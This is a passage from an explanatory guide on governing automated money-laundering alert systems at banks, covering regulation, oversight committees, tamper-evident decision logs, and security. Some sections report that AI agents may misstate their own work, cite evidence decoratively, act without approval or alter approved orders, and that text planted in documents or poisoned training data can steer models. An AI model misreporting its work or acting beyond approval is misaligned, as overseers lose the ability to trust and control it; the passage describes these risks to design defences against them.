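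Article 9 requires the management body to approve internal policies, and at least the compliance manager to approve procedures and controls. A rule that closes 4,000 alerts a month seems to be a control, so the head of the alert team could not introduce it alone. The software supplier could not do so either, because Article 18 forbids banks to outsource approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A closing rule seems to count as one of these criteria even though the system has already raised the alert, because a suspicious transaction can go undetected if nobody reads the alert.

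A compliance function can have all this authority and still fail for lack of money. TD Bank's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to money laundering offences in October 2024. According to the US Department of Justice, executives had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring programme, so the bank failed mainly by not acting on what it knew.

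The data protection officer (DPO) reviews the proposal from the customer's point of view. The GDPR requires a company to assess the impact in advance if it systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. If the company has a DPO, it must ask for the DPO's advice on the assessment. The company may not tell the DPO how to do this job, or dismiss the DPO for doing it, but management can overrule the DPO's advice.

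Closing an alert rarely harms the customer whose payment raised it, so Article 22 of the GDPR will usually not apply to the closure. The data protection officer may be more interested in which customers' alerts stay open, because those customers still have to answer questions.

DPOs are of little use when they judge their own work. In X-FAB Dresden (C-453/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a DPO has a conflict of interest if another role lets them determine the purposes and means of processing personal data. A head of compliance who chose the monitoring system and also serves as DPO would probably have such a conflict.

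### Effective challenge

The validators test whether the model is good enough for the proposed use. Their work follows a standard from American bank supervision called effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011.

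Effective challenge requires people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence in the organisation to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw may lack the standing to delay the launch. A well-known outside consultant may lack independence if the alert team chose the consultant and will decide on the next contract.

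The alert team's proposal also shows why validation has to cover a model's use as well as its accuracy. The bank built its scoring model to rank alerts so that reviewers would read the most suspicious ones first. If the model ranks a suspicious alert too low, a reviewer still reads it, only later. Once the system closes everything at the bottom of the list, no reviewer reads that alert, and the bank misses the suspicious activity. Under SR 26-2, it is sound practice to consider additional analysis of the new use and to review the existing controls when extending a model beyond its original application.

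In the example, the validators find that 5 of the 8 suspicious alerts each month concern accounts less than six months old, although such accounts produce only 600 of the 4,000 alerts. Criminals often move money through newly opened accounts, and the model has little history to judge them by. The validators therefore set the condition that reviewers still read alerts on new accounts. The system would then close 3,400 alerts a month, including about 3 that reviewers would have found suspicious, and the bank would still save 850 hours.

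A condition set by validators counts as effective challenge only if the company applies it to the working system. Validators can often recommend changes but not delay a launch, so a business unit can accept a recommendation and then postpone it every quarter. Validation can also fail when validators depend on the developers for their data. Here the data come from reviewers' earlier decisions, so if reviewers usually dismiss a certain kind of laundering, the validators will conclude that the model is right to dismiss it too. The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes, which is harder for money laundering than for loans because a bank may never learn that it missed a case.

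The guidance allows a bank to organise validation as it likes, including where the reviewers sit in its hierarchy, as long as the review is rigorous and effective. In most cases, the bank should validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need forces the bank to use the model before then, it should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

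### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for these.

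A compliance system can combine fixed rules, statistical models and AI agents. In the invented bank, the guidance would cover the statistical model that scores alerts, but not a rule that flags every cash deposit above a fixed sum or an AI agent that reads the case and recommends closure. The proposed closing rule compares a score with a limit. A bank could try to treat it as a fixed rule, but it depends entirely on the model's score, and the guidance covers how banks use a model's output. A bank that did only what the guidance requires could therefore subject the scoring model to expert challenge without doing the same for the agent's written verdicts.

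This leaves American banks with less guidance on AI agents than on much older technology. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The same reform withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk principles applied to systems for detecting money laundering. American law still requires banks to have a compliance officer and independent testing of their anti-money-laundering programmes, so the agent faces some scrutiny.

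A company designing its own supervision would be sensible to apply effective challenge to the whole path from payment to closed alert, because it makes no difference to a customer whose fraud report goes unread whether a rule, a model or an agent closed the case.

### The committee

The AI committee receives the proposal with the opinions of compliance, the data protection officer and the validators. Its members usually come from operations, technology, risk, compliance and legal, and it is mainly useful for finding problems that no single department is responsible for.

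In this example, the committee finds that the DPO gave an opinion on the first version of the proposal, which treated all low-scoring alerts alike, before the validators added a condition that sends alerts on new accounts to human reviewers. Many people with new accounts may be recent immigrants, who would face more questions than long-standing customers with the same score. The committee sends the amended version back to the DPO, who asks for a check on whether the condition unfairly affects particular nationalities. If each body had only signed a form, the bank could have collected every signature without anyone noticing that the signatures were for different versions.

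Each member of a large committee can assume that another has read the annex to a proposal, and members with a full agenda tend to rely on the presenter, who is usually the proposal's author. It helps if the author has no vote, the chair is named as answerable for the decision, and the minutes record objections. The committee also needs to see a proposal early, because refusing it is much harder once the software is finished and the reviewers have been told about their new jobs.

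### The accountable senior manager and the board

The senior manager must decide whether saving 850 hours of work justifies losing about 3 suspicious alerts a month. No validator can answer that, because it depends on how the bank uses the hours. If reviewers spend them searching payments the system never flagged, they may well find more than 3 illicit ones. If the bank cuts the reviewers' jobs instead, the proposal saves money but the bank catches fewer criminals. The same person should therefore decide on both the closing rule and the staffing.

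Under Britain's senior managers regime, when a financial firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the FCA can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. However, responsibility for an automated system is easily divided. One manager may run the alert team, another the technology and a third financial crime controls, so each can plausibly blame the others. A firm can avoid this by making one manager responsible for each system and recording what that person knew when approving a change.

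What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when software closes thousands of cases. In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, industry contacts and AI testing programmes. The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, objects that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, and sees a gap in senior management's accountability.

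Other lawyers expect the regulator to get tougher. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that they warn of supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA detected at more than 200 firms. Both views could be right, in which case the regulator might penalise managers under general duties without having spelled out how those duties apply to AI.

The board should decide whether the bank may close alerts automatically at all, and for which kinds of cases. It should not choose the score below which alerts close. In its draft practices, the FSB suggests that boards set such boundaries as part of the bank's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk the bank is willing to take. Boards could, for instance, prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas.

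The board depends on reports written by the people it supervises to see whether the bank stays within its limits. The FSB describes large financial groups that set targets for AI adoption, covering productivity, cost and softer benefits, but found it hard to choose suitable measures. Hours saved are easy to count, but a board that sees only those will conclude that automatic closure is a success, whatever happens to the 3 suspicious alerts. The board should also ask for the results of checks on closed alerts, the number of objections that management overruled, and any unresolved audit findings.

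### Internal audit

Internal audit comes last and checks whether everyone else did what they had committed to do. Under SR 26-2, auditors evaluate whether the bank's validation is rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. They would generally not validate the model again.

Six months after the launch, the auditors in this example sample closed alerts and find several on accounts that are only weeks old. The programmers had used the date the customer joined the bank instead of the date the account opened, so the system did not apply the validators' condition to new accounts held by long-standing customers. Auditors who read only the policy, the minutes and the validation report would have missed the error, because those documents were all in order.

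The auditors can rate the finding as serious and report it to the board's audit committee, but they normally cannot change the software, since they would then be auditing their own work. They therefore depend on others to act. TD Bank's auditors raised their concerns repeatedly while the unmonitored payments continued. An audit committee can reduce the risk of inaction by setting a deadline for each serious finding and requiring the senior manager to explain any delay in person.

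### How far the guidance and the law bind

The FSB published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the first four cover strategy and oversight, accountability, risk management and adaptability across the organisation. The other eight apply to individual systems and cover risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers. After the consultation, the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

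The practices are voluntary, and respondents to the draft disagreed about that approach. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, wanted the practices to stay broad and asked authorities not to turn them or the case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found the draft clearly written but weak on enforceability and specificity. This criticism has some force on the question of who may decide what, because a bank could truthfully report that it has "clear responsibilities" even if the compliance officer's only responsibility is to be informed.

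The EU's anti-money laundering regulation is narrower and firmer. It creates specific posts, gives the people who hold them direct access to management and protects the compliance officer, and authorities can enforce these requirements. But it has no equivalent of the American standard for people who challenge a model, so a bank could fill every required post without employing anyone able to test the scoring model. The FCA's approach lies between the two. It uses examples to illustrate duties that already bind firms.

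The British regulator, the FCA, has also gone further than the American ones on AI agents. In November, its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. An international bank can therefore expect British supervisors to ask about AI agents that the American model guidance does not cover.

### A supervisory body defined in law

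Italy's corporate liability law has provided for a supervisory body for 25 years. Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes a company liable for certain crimes, including money laundering, that its managers or employees commit in the company's interest or to its advantage. A convicted company faces a fine and in some cases a temporary ban on certain activities.

Under Article 6, a company can escape liability for a crime by a senior manager if it proves four things:

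- before the crime, management had adopted and effectively implemented an organisational model, which here means a set of rules and controls suited to preventing crimes of that kind;
- the company had entrusted a body with supervising the model and keeping it up to date, and that body had autonomous powers of initiative and control;
- the manager committed the crime by fraudulently evading the model;
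- the body did not neglect its supervision.

This body, the *organismo di vigilanza*, often combines outside experts with internal members such as the head of audit. The model must require staff to send the body information, and the body can open its own inquiries. It normally cannot dismiss anyone or rewrite a procedure, so it reports to the board and proposes changes. It has influence because a written warning that the board ignored may later help a prosecutor show that the model existed only on paper.

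Courts have looked closely at whether supervisory bodies are independent. A fire at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in 2007, and the courts convicted the company as well as several managers. The company's defence under the decree failed partly because a member of the supervisory body also managed the department responsible for safety, and so was supervising his own work. An AI committee would have the same problem if the head of the alert team judged the automatic closure of alerts.

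Another case concerned how closely the body must watch individual decisions. The chairman and chief executive of the construction company Impregilo had changed a draft press release and given investors false information. In 2014, Italy's Court of Cassation overturned the company's acquittal, criticising a supervisory body that had no effective control over what the two men published. But in a judgment published in 2022, the same court upheld a later acquittal. It reasoned that the body must supervise the model as a whole but does not have to check each act of senior managers.

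If the 2022 reasoning is applied to automatic closure, the *organismo* would ask whether the bank has a proper procedure for approving closing rules, whether staff followed it, and whether problems reach the board. That is a realistic workload for a small body. The *organismo* would not approve the rules itself or read the closed alerts, so somebody else has to look at the alerts.

The Italian design is attractive because it gives shareholders a financial reason to want an independent supervisor. But companies may aim to satisfy a judge rather than prevent crimes, and write long manuals for that purpose. Acquittals on this ground have been rare, so the reward is also uncertain.

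### A central committee or the business units

Companies can give one central committee authority over all their automated systems, leave it with the business units, or divide it between the two. A central committee applies the same standard everywhere and makes better use of scarce experts. It can also notice when two departments rely on the same flawed data. Business units know their own customers and the criminals they face better, and they can react to a new kind of fraud within hours, while a committee that meets once a month can't.

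One global bank in the FSB's case studies began with decentralised AI development, found that this approach had limits, and created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive. The group chooses priorities, coordinates AI adoption across the bank and ensures that business lines apply the same standards on risk, security and compliance. This may well have made the bank more consistent. But the FSB describes the group as an "enterprise accelerator", and people whose job is to spread AI quickly are badly placed to refuse a system, so the bank would still need independent validators with the power to reject one.

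Dividing authority by risk seems better than either extreme. The alert team could send more cases to human reviewers on its own authority, for instance during a wave of fraud, and tell the committee afterwards. The extra review can inconvenience customers, so it needs a time limit. Any change that removes human review would go to the committee first.

A series of small changes can get around such a rule. If the committee sees only changes that affect more than 1,000 alerts a month, the alert team can make a change each month from January to April that closes 900 more alerts a month. By April the system is closing 3,600 extra alerts a month without central approval. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the committee's last review.

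Outside banking, the law requires fewer of these bodies, but a works council can have more power over a system's introduction than most compliance officers do. In Germany, an elected works council has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. An employer that wants software to flag staff for investigation therefore needs the council's agreement or a decision from a conciliation board.

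### What smaller firms can do

A payment company with 40 employees cannot staff seven bodies, and regulators do not expect it to. The FSB lets smaller institutions apply only the practices relevant to them. The OCC has clarified that its guidance does not require community banks to validate models every year. Under the EU's money laundering regulation, one person may serve as both compliance manager and compliance officer if the firm's size and low risk justify it, and an external expert can test the controls if there is no independent audit function. Italy lets a small company's management perform the tasks of the *organismo*, though the body then loses most of the independence that makes it useful.

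The most important separation to keep is between the person who proposes a change and the person who approves it. In the small payment company, the head of operations could propose the closing rule, a director responsible for compliance could decide on it, and an outside specialist could test the system before launch and once a year afterwards. The specialist should report to the director, not to operations. An external data protection officer can serve several firms. If nobody in the company can explain why the software gives an alert a low score, the director should probably refuse automatic closure and accept the extra work of reviewing the alerts.

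### Whether these bodies change outcomes

There is very little direct evidence that supervisory committees improve automated decisions. In the most relevant case in the FSB's report, a large bank uses an AI agent to look for new kinds of fraud and propose rules to detect them. A team of fraud analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped reduce fraud losses over six months by more than 20% from the same period a year earlier. The case study does not report how many rules the analysts rejected or compare the results with those of unapproved rules, so the approval step may have prevented bad rules or only delayed good ones.

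Better statistical evidence exists for risk management in general. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, rated large American banking groups by the strength and independence of their risk management. Groups with higher ratings before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This supports giving supervisors independence and rank, but cautious banks may also be more likely to appoint strong risk managers, and lending differs from closing alerts.

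Companies could produce better evidence themselves with little effort. A committee can record each proposal before and after review, and later compare the results with the forecasts. In the invented bank, the record would show that the validators' condition kept 5 suspicious alerts a month in front of reviewers and took 150 hours. A committee that has approved 60 proposals in a row without changing any would have to explain why. One good explanation may be that people prepare more carefully when they expect hard questions. A company could test this by submitting a deliberately flawed proposal and seeing whether the committee finds the flaw.

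## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

The auditors at the invented bank found the mistake about new accounts by sampling closed alerts. They could find it only because the bank had stored, for each alert, the date the system used to calculate the account's age. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a particular decision was made, including the system version and the people involved. It depends on a decision log, which records a decision's inputs, system version, output, human actions and reasons.

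### What a decision log contains

Suppose a European bank closes a café owner's account on 9 September 2027, on the recommendation of its customer risk model. She complains in December. The table shows an invented example of the bank's log entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input data and source | Cash deposits of €38,400 in August, from the payments ledger; expected cash income of €12,000 a month, from a 2024 questionnaire |
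| Model and rule versions | Risk model 4.2; rule set 31 |
| Score and threshold | 0.87; closure recommended from 0.80 |
| Evidence shown | List of deposits, the questionnaire, the three factors that raised the score most |
| Reviewer | Employee 0417, with authority to keep or close small business accounts |
| Time spent | Six minutes, from 10:42 to 10:48 |
| Change made | None; the reviewer accepted the recommendation |
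| Reason | Cash deposits far above declared income |

This entry lets a complaints officer work out what happened. The August deposits were more than three times the declared income, which pushed the score over the threshold, and a reviewer with the power to keep the account open agreed after six minutes. But the owner had told the bank by letter in July that she had opened a second café. That letter, which explained the deposits, is in the bank's correspondence files but not in the evidence shown to the reviewer, so the review probably fell short of meaningful human intervention. If the log had contained only the reviewer's name and the word "approved", the bank could have proved that a person took part, but not what that person knew.

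The table lists the reviewer's authority because an organisation chart is poor evidence of oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wants companies to be able to show who the reviewer was, what that person could decide, what triggered the intervention and where the case could go next. The recorded threshold should also link to the committee decision that approved it.

In January, the supplier of the risk model tells the bank that version 4.2 counted some cash deposits twice. The bank introduced this version gradually during the first half of September, while some servers still ran version 4.1. It closed 64 accounts on the model's recommendation in that fortnight. The version field shows that 4.2 scored 23 of them, including the café owner's, so the bank can reopen those cases.

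Without the version field, the bank cannot tell whether the faulty version scored the café owner. The date does not help, because both versions were running then. Running her data through the corrected version, 4.3, gives a score of 0.61, but this does not show which version produced the 0.87, because 4.3 differs from 4.1 in other ways too. The bank cannot test her data on the two old versions, because the supplier hosts the model and has deleted them. The bank must then reopen all 64 cases or risk leaving some of the 23 affected customers without a remedy.

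Automatic decisions need entries too. When the system closes an alert by itself, the entry should identify the closing rule instead of a reviewer. For payments that raise no alert, a short entry with the score, threshold and versions is enough. If a version later turns out to be faulty, the bank can use these entries to find the payments that version let through. A million entries a month, at 500 bytes each, take up about 500 megabytes, which costs very little to store.

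### Detecting later changes to the log

An employee who approved a bad closure has a motive to rewrite the reason afterwards. Access controls make this harder, but a database administrator can usually still change the record. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, though it does not prevent them.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

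h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. A bank could run the log as follows:

1. It chooses a fixed starting value, h(0).
2. After the first decision, the system calculates h(1) from h(0) and the entry r(1), and stores the entry with its hash.
3. It calculates h(2) from h(1) and r(2), so h(2) depends on both entries. It continues in this way through the day.
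4. After the last entry, number 500, the bank sends h(500) to an outside party, such as its external auditor, who keeps it with the date.
5. To check the log later, the auditor recalculates every hash from h(0) onwards and compares the result with the stored h(500).

If someone changes the reason in entry 212 a week later, the entry no longer matches h(212). The person can recalculate that hash and the 288 after it to make the log consistent again, but the new h(500) will differ from the auditor's copy. Without the outside copy, anyone who controlled the whole log could rewrite it unnoticed. Changes made before the bank sends the day's hash can also go unnoticed, so a bank that worries about this should send one every hour or every few minutes. The bank also needs a separate backup, because a mismatch shows that something changed but not what the original entry contained.

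A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the bank wrote it. If a reviewer types a false reason, the chain preserves it. It also cannot show that the log is complete, because a decision that was never logged leaves no gap. To find missing entries, the bank has to compare the log with a source that other people control. If the payments ledger contains 1,000,000 payments for the month and the log has entries for only 999,970, someone needs to explain the other 30.

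### Why AI agents are harder to trace

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same data. A statistical model usually does too if the bank has kept the exact version, but an AI agent may not. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared 2,957 runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In one task, the agents investigated transaction alerts using a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, then had to escalate each alert, dismiss it or ask for more investigation. Most agents handled the same 50 alerts, three or eight times each.

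Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, Claude Opus 4 on 72% and Gemini Flash on 68%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached the same decision in all eight runs on every alert. Three runs show only part of the variation. An agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all of three runs, but only about a 43% chance in all of eight.

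These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. Settings also affect consistency. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports fully consistent outputs on financial tasks at a temperature of zero, which minimizes random choice, though it found larger models less consistent than small ones. However, consistency doesn't prove quality. In Khatchadourian's alert task, a text-only version of IBM's Granite 3.3 made perfectly consistent decisions without looking anything up.

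Identical decisions can also follow different investigations. Sonnet used the same tools in the same order on only 44% of the alerts. In the other task, which involved faulty data records, it repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its sequence of tools on only 26%. One record contained a negative trade price. Sonnet's recorded decision in all three runs was to quarantine it, but only the first run also included a call to the tool for escalating a case to a human. A log of final answers would have contained three identical entries. Some differences in tool use are harmless, such as two lookups in reverse order, but a bank would want to know about a skipped sanctions check.

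The study's own logs were misleading. They gave the temperature for the Claude models as zero, although the software had never sent that setting to the supplier. When the software could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer to an alert, it entered "investigate", and the log did not distinguish these default entries from decisions the agent had made. A hash chain would not have caught either error, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded. The software also rewrote the logs of cases with changing decisions and left the tool results blank, so nobody could check afterwards whether the evidence supported the answers.

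An outside supplier can update a model without changing its product name and later withdraw the old version. The bank should therefore log the most exact version identifier it can get, the instructions given to the model, the settings it actually sent, and every tool call with its inputs, results and errors. Fixing the seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, does not guarantee that a remote service will repeat its answer.

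An agent's own account of its work cannot replace these records, because it may omit a lookup or describe one that never took place. The account can help a reviewer, human or AI, find the main points, but it can also sway their judgment. It is safer for the surrounding software to write the log. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a layer that handles an agent's exchanges with tools, data and other agents, and produces the audit records. If several agents share a case, the log should also record every handoff between them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends.

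Since an agent may not repeat itself, a bank has to decide what it wants to learn from a replay. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, define four kinds:

- Playback displays the stored record without running anything again.
- Tool-stub replay runs the steps again but supplies the recorded results of outside calls.
- Retrieval-stub replay fetches the documents afresh and keeps the other outside results fixed.
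- A live re-run repeats everything on current systems.

Playback is the most useful for the café owner's complaint because it shows what the reviewer saw in September. A live re-run in January would show only what the bank would decide now.

### Linking conclusions to evidence

A log can contain every document an agent fetched and still not show which ones led to its conclusion. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, designed a system for money laundering alerts that is meant to show this link. Each piece of evidence, such as a transaction, a customer detail or a paragraph of bank policy, has an identifier and a timestamp. A language model must cite these identifiers for its factual claims and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its conclusion. A separate program checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates the model states match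 them. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

A model can pass these checks with what Torres and colleagues call "decorative citations", which point to relevant documents that did not influence the decision. To detect them, the system removes an important piece of evidence and runs the model again. If the deposits were really the reason for escalating a case, removing them should change the recommendation or its reasons.

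The researchers tested the design mainly on SynthAML10, a synthetic dataset of more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of a real bank's data. They compared a language model alone, one with evidence retrieval, and the full system.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contains the facts mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
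| Appropriate change after removal of key evidence | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, thresholds or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Retrieval nearly eliminated invented citations, which a program can check for, but even the full system failed the removal test about a quarter of the time. A valid citation in a log therefore shows that the model had the document, but not that the decision depended on it. The measure in the second row is also lenient, because it only looks for matching names and figures. In Khatchadourian's example, a claim that an account exceeded a limit can match the evidence on both numbers even though the account was below the limit.

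The full system also made better decisions. Of the alerts it escalated, 53% were suspicious, compared with 31% for the language model alone and 46% for a conventional model that analyses networks of transactions. But the policy documents and case summaries were tidy texts written or generated for the experiment. Real case files contain scanned letters and contradictory notes, so a bank should expect lower figures until it has run its own test.

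If a model cites a document that does not exist and then corrects itself, a log with only the final version makes the process look more reliable than it was. Khatchadourian recommends logging each retry separately from the attempt before it. A bank could then count how often each model needs correcting, and a rise in that number might be an early sign that the supplier has changed something.

### Recording approval as a transaction

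An entry stating that a manager approved a closure does not prove that the manager approved this particular closure on this evidence. Such an entry is even weaker proof when an AI agent carries out the action, because the agent may hold the password for it while the person approving it works in a different program. The agent could then act without approval, or change the order after the person approves it.

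Bindschaedler and colleagues propose making an irreversible action conditional on a reviewer's approval. When the reviewer approves an item, the system adds a record to a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes. The record contains a snapshot of the evidence shown, the policy version in force and a hash of the exact item approved. A separate program, which alone holds the credential for the action, checks that the record matches the item and the policy, and that the process included the required approval step. If any check fails, the program does not act.

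In the café owner's case, the agent could recommend closing the account but not close it. If the agent added her savings account to the order after approval, the hash would no longer match that of the approved order and the closure would fail.

The design also covers companies that reuse earlier approvals. If a person has already decided an equivalent case under the same policy version, the system can apply that decision, but it must write a new record that points to the original. An auditor can then separate the cases a person read from those the system decided by precedent.

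The researchers tested the design on 271,035 existing records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, none of them from compliance work. For all 252,386 records with stored content, playback reproduced the recorded hash, which shows that the stored material came back intact. The test did not rerun any AI model. The system's check for required approvals was correct on all 999 artificial workflows, including some with a missing or unsuitable approval step.

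In the translation records, one rule let short, apparently low-risk passages skip human review. It raised the share of reviews skipped by about 8 percentage points, and in roughly 63% of the additional cases the outcome differed from the human editors' decision. Because the ledger identified the rule behind each skipped review, the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to this rule. A bank could examine a rule for closing alerts in the same way, but only if people still review some of the alerts the rule would close, so that there are human decisions to compare against.

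The guarantee depends on the ledger and the checking program working as specified, and on the agent having no other way to get the credential. It also covers only whether the action was authorized, not whether the decision was correct. Employee 0417 had the power to close the café owner's account and approved exactly that, so the system would have allowed the closure without the July letter.

### Logging and retention duties

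The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the times of use, the reference database, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. The article has no such list for software that an employer uses to flag staff for investigation. Technical standards were supposed to help providers comply, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, cites delays in preparing them.

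Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a company whose supplier stores the logs should secure access to them in its contract with the supplier.

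Companies must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Dutch fine against Uber in August 2026 concerned driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. If a platform had deleted its logs after six months, it would have had little evidence left to defend such decisions, as would drivers who wanted to challenge them.

Financial institutions must keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties will usually not apply to systems for detecting money laundering, because these will not ordinarily be high-risk, as the law firm William Fry also notes. From July 2027, Article 77 of the European Union's money laundering regulation will be the more important source of record-keeping duties for transaction monitoring.

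Article 77 requires a bank to keep a record of each assessment of possible suspicion, including the information and circumstances it considered and the result, even if it reported nothing. This covers alerts that reviewers dismissed, and it seems to cover alerts that software closed automatically, since the bank used the software to assess the transaction. The bank may not redact the records. If it used information from a partnership with other banks to refuse or drop a customer, it must record that the information came from the partnership.

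The article does not mention model versions, thresholds or the time a reviewer spent. A bank could argue that it had recorded every circumstance it considered and still be unable to say whether version 4.1 or 4.2 scored the café owner. The log must also be searchable, because the financial intelligence unit can demand information within five working days, or less than 24 hours in urgent cases.

A bank must keep the records for five years after the business relationship ends. For the café owner, that means until September 2032. If another customer triggers an alert in 2028 and stays with the bank until 2050, the bank must keep the record of that alert until 2055. For a one-off transaction or a refused applicant, the five years start at once.

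### Long retention and data minimisation

The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need, a principle called data minimisation, and to keep it no longer than necessary. But decisions are easier to reconstruct when a log holds more data and keeps it for longer. At the invented bank, 9,990 of the 10,790 alerts each month concern legitimate payments, so most of the alert log describes people who did nothing wrong, and their data is sometimes kept for decades. The log also records how long each reviewer spends on a case, so it can be used to monitor staff.

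The money laundering regulation settles part of this conflict. It obliges banks to keep the records and forbids them to use the data for commercial purposes. After five years they must delete personal data, unless another law sets a different period or an authority requires them to keep it for up to five more years in a particular case. The regulation does not specify what to do with material beyond the required record, such as an agent's rejected drafts or the reviewers' timings. A bank could keep the assessment and its evidence for the full legal period and delete the rest once the time for complaints and audits has passed. It can keep model versions, thresholds and committee decisions much longer, because they contain little personal data.

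Banks can also store fewer copies, because Article 77 lets them keep a reference to a document instead, provided that they can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. One passport scan can then serve 40 alerts. The reference has to lead to a fixed version, so a link to the customer's current profile, which changes, would not qualify. Torres and colleagues reduce the data earlier, by letting the model retrieve only necessary evidence that it is authorized to access.

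Once the bank deletes entry r(i) from a tamper-evident log, nobody can recalculate h(i), and the check fails from that point on. The bank can avoid this by calculating a separate hash of each entry, d(i) = H(s(i), r(i)), where s(i) is a random number, and then building the chain from those hashes, with h(i) = H(h(i−1), d(i)). When the retention period ends, it deletes the entry and the random number but keeps d(i), so an auditor can still check the chain. Many entries are easy to guess, so without the random number, someone could hash the sentence "account closed, cash deposits too high" with each customer's name and see which result matched d(i).

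## Protecting the algorithm, its data and its settings

Algorithm security means preventing people from altering or exploiting a system's decisions without authority. A tamper-evident log can reveal that someone rewrote a past decision, but it cannot stop anyone from influencing future ones. An employee can alter decisions by changing a threshold without approval. A money launderer can exploit them without access to the bank's computers, by arranging payments so that the model gives them low scores. Accidental faults can do as much damage, but attackers search for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly.

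### Five things to protect

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines terms for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model produces a wrong result. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the model itself. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when an input contains a hidden trigger. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or the people in its training data. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in a document that a language model will process.

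The classification's index has no entry for an employee who changes a threshold on the settings page. A company therefore needs a longer list, and the table gives one for a bank.

| What to protect | Possible harm | Main controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data and documents | A forged payslip lowers a risk score, or text in a letter steers an AI agent | Confirm important facts with an independent source; limit what the agent can do | Compliance function |
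| Training data | False labels teach the model to ignore a kind of crime | Record where each label came from; review a sample again | Model validators |
| The model | Someone replaces it, or copies it to practise evasion | Restrict access; check the model file's hash; limit outside queries | IT security, then internal audit |
| Thresholds and exception lists | Alerts disappear | Separate approval, tests on past cases, expiry dates | Compliance function; the AI committee for large changes |
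| Supplier updates | Thousands of decisions change overnight | Advance notice; comparison of old and new versions | Model validators |

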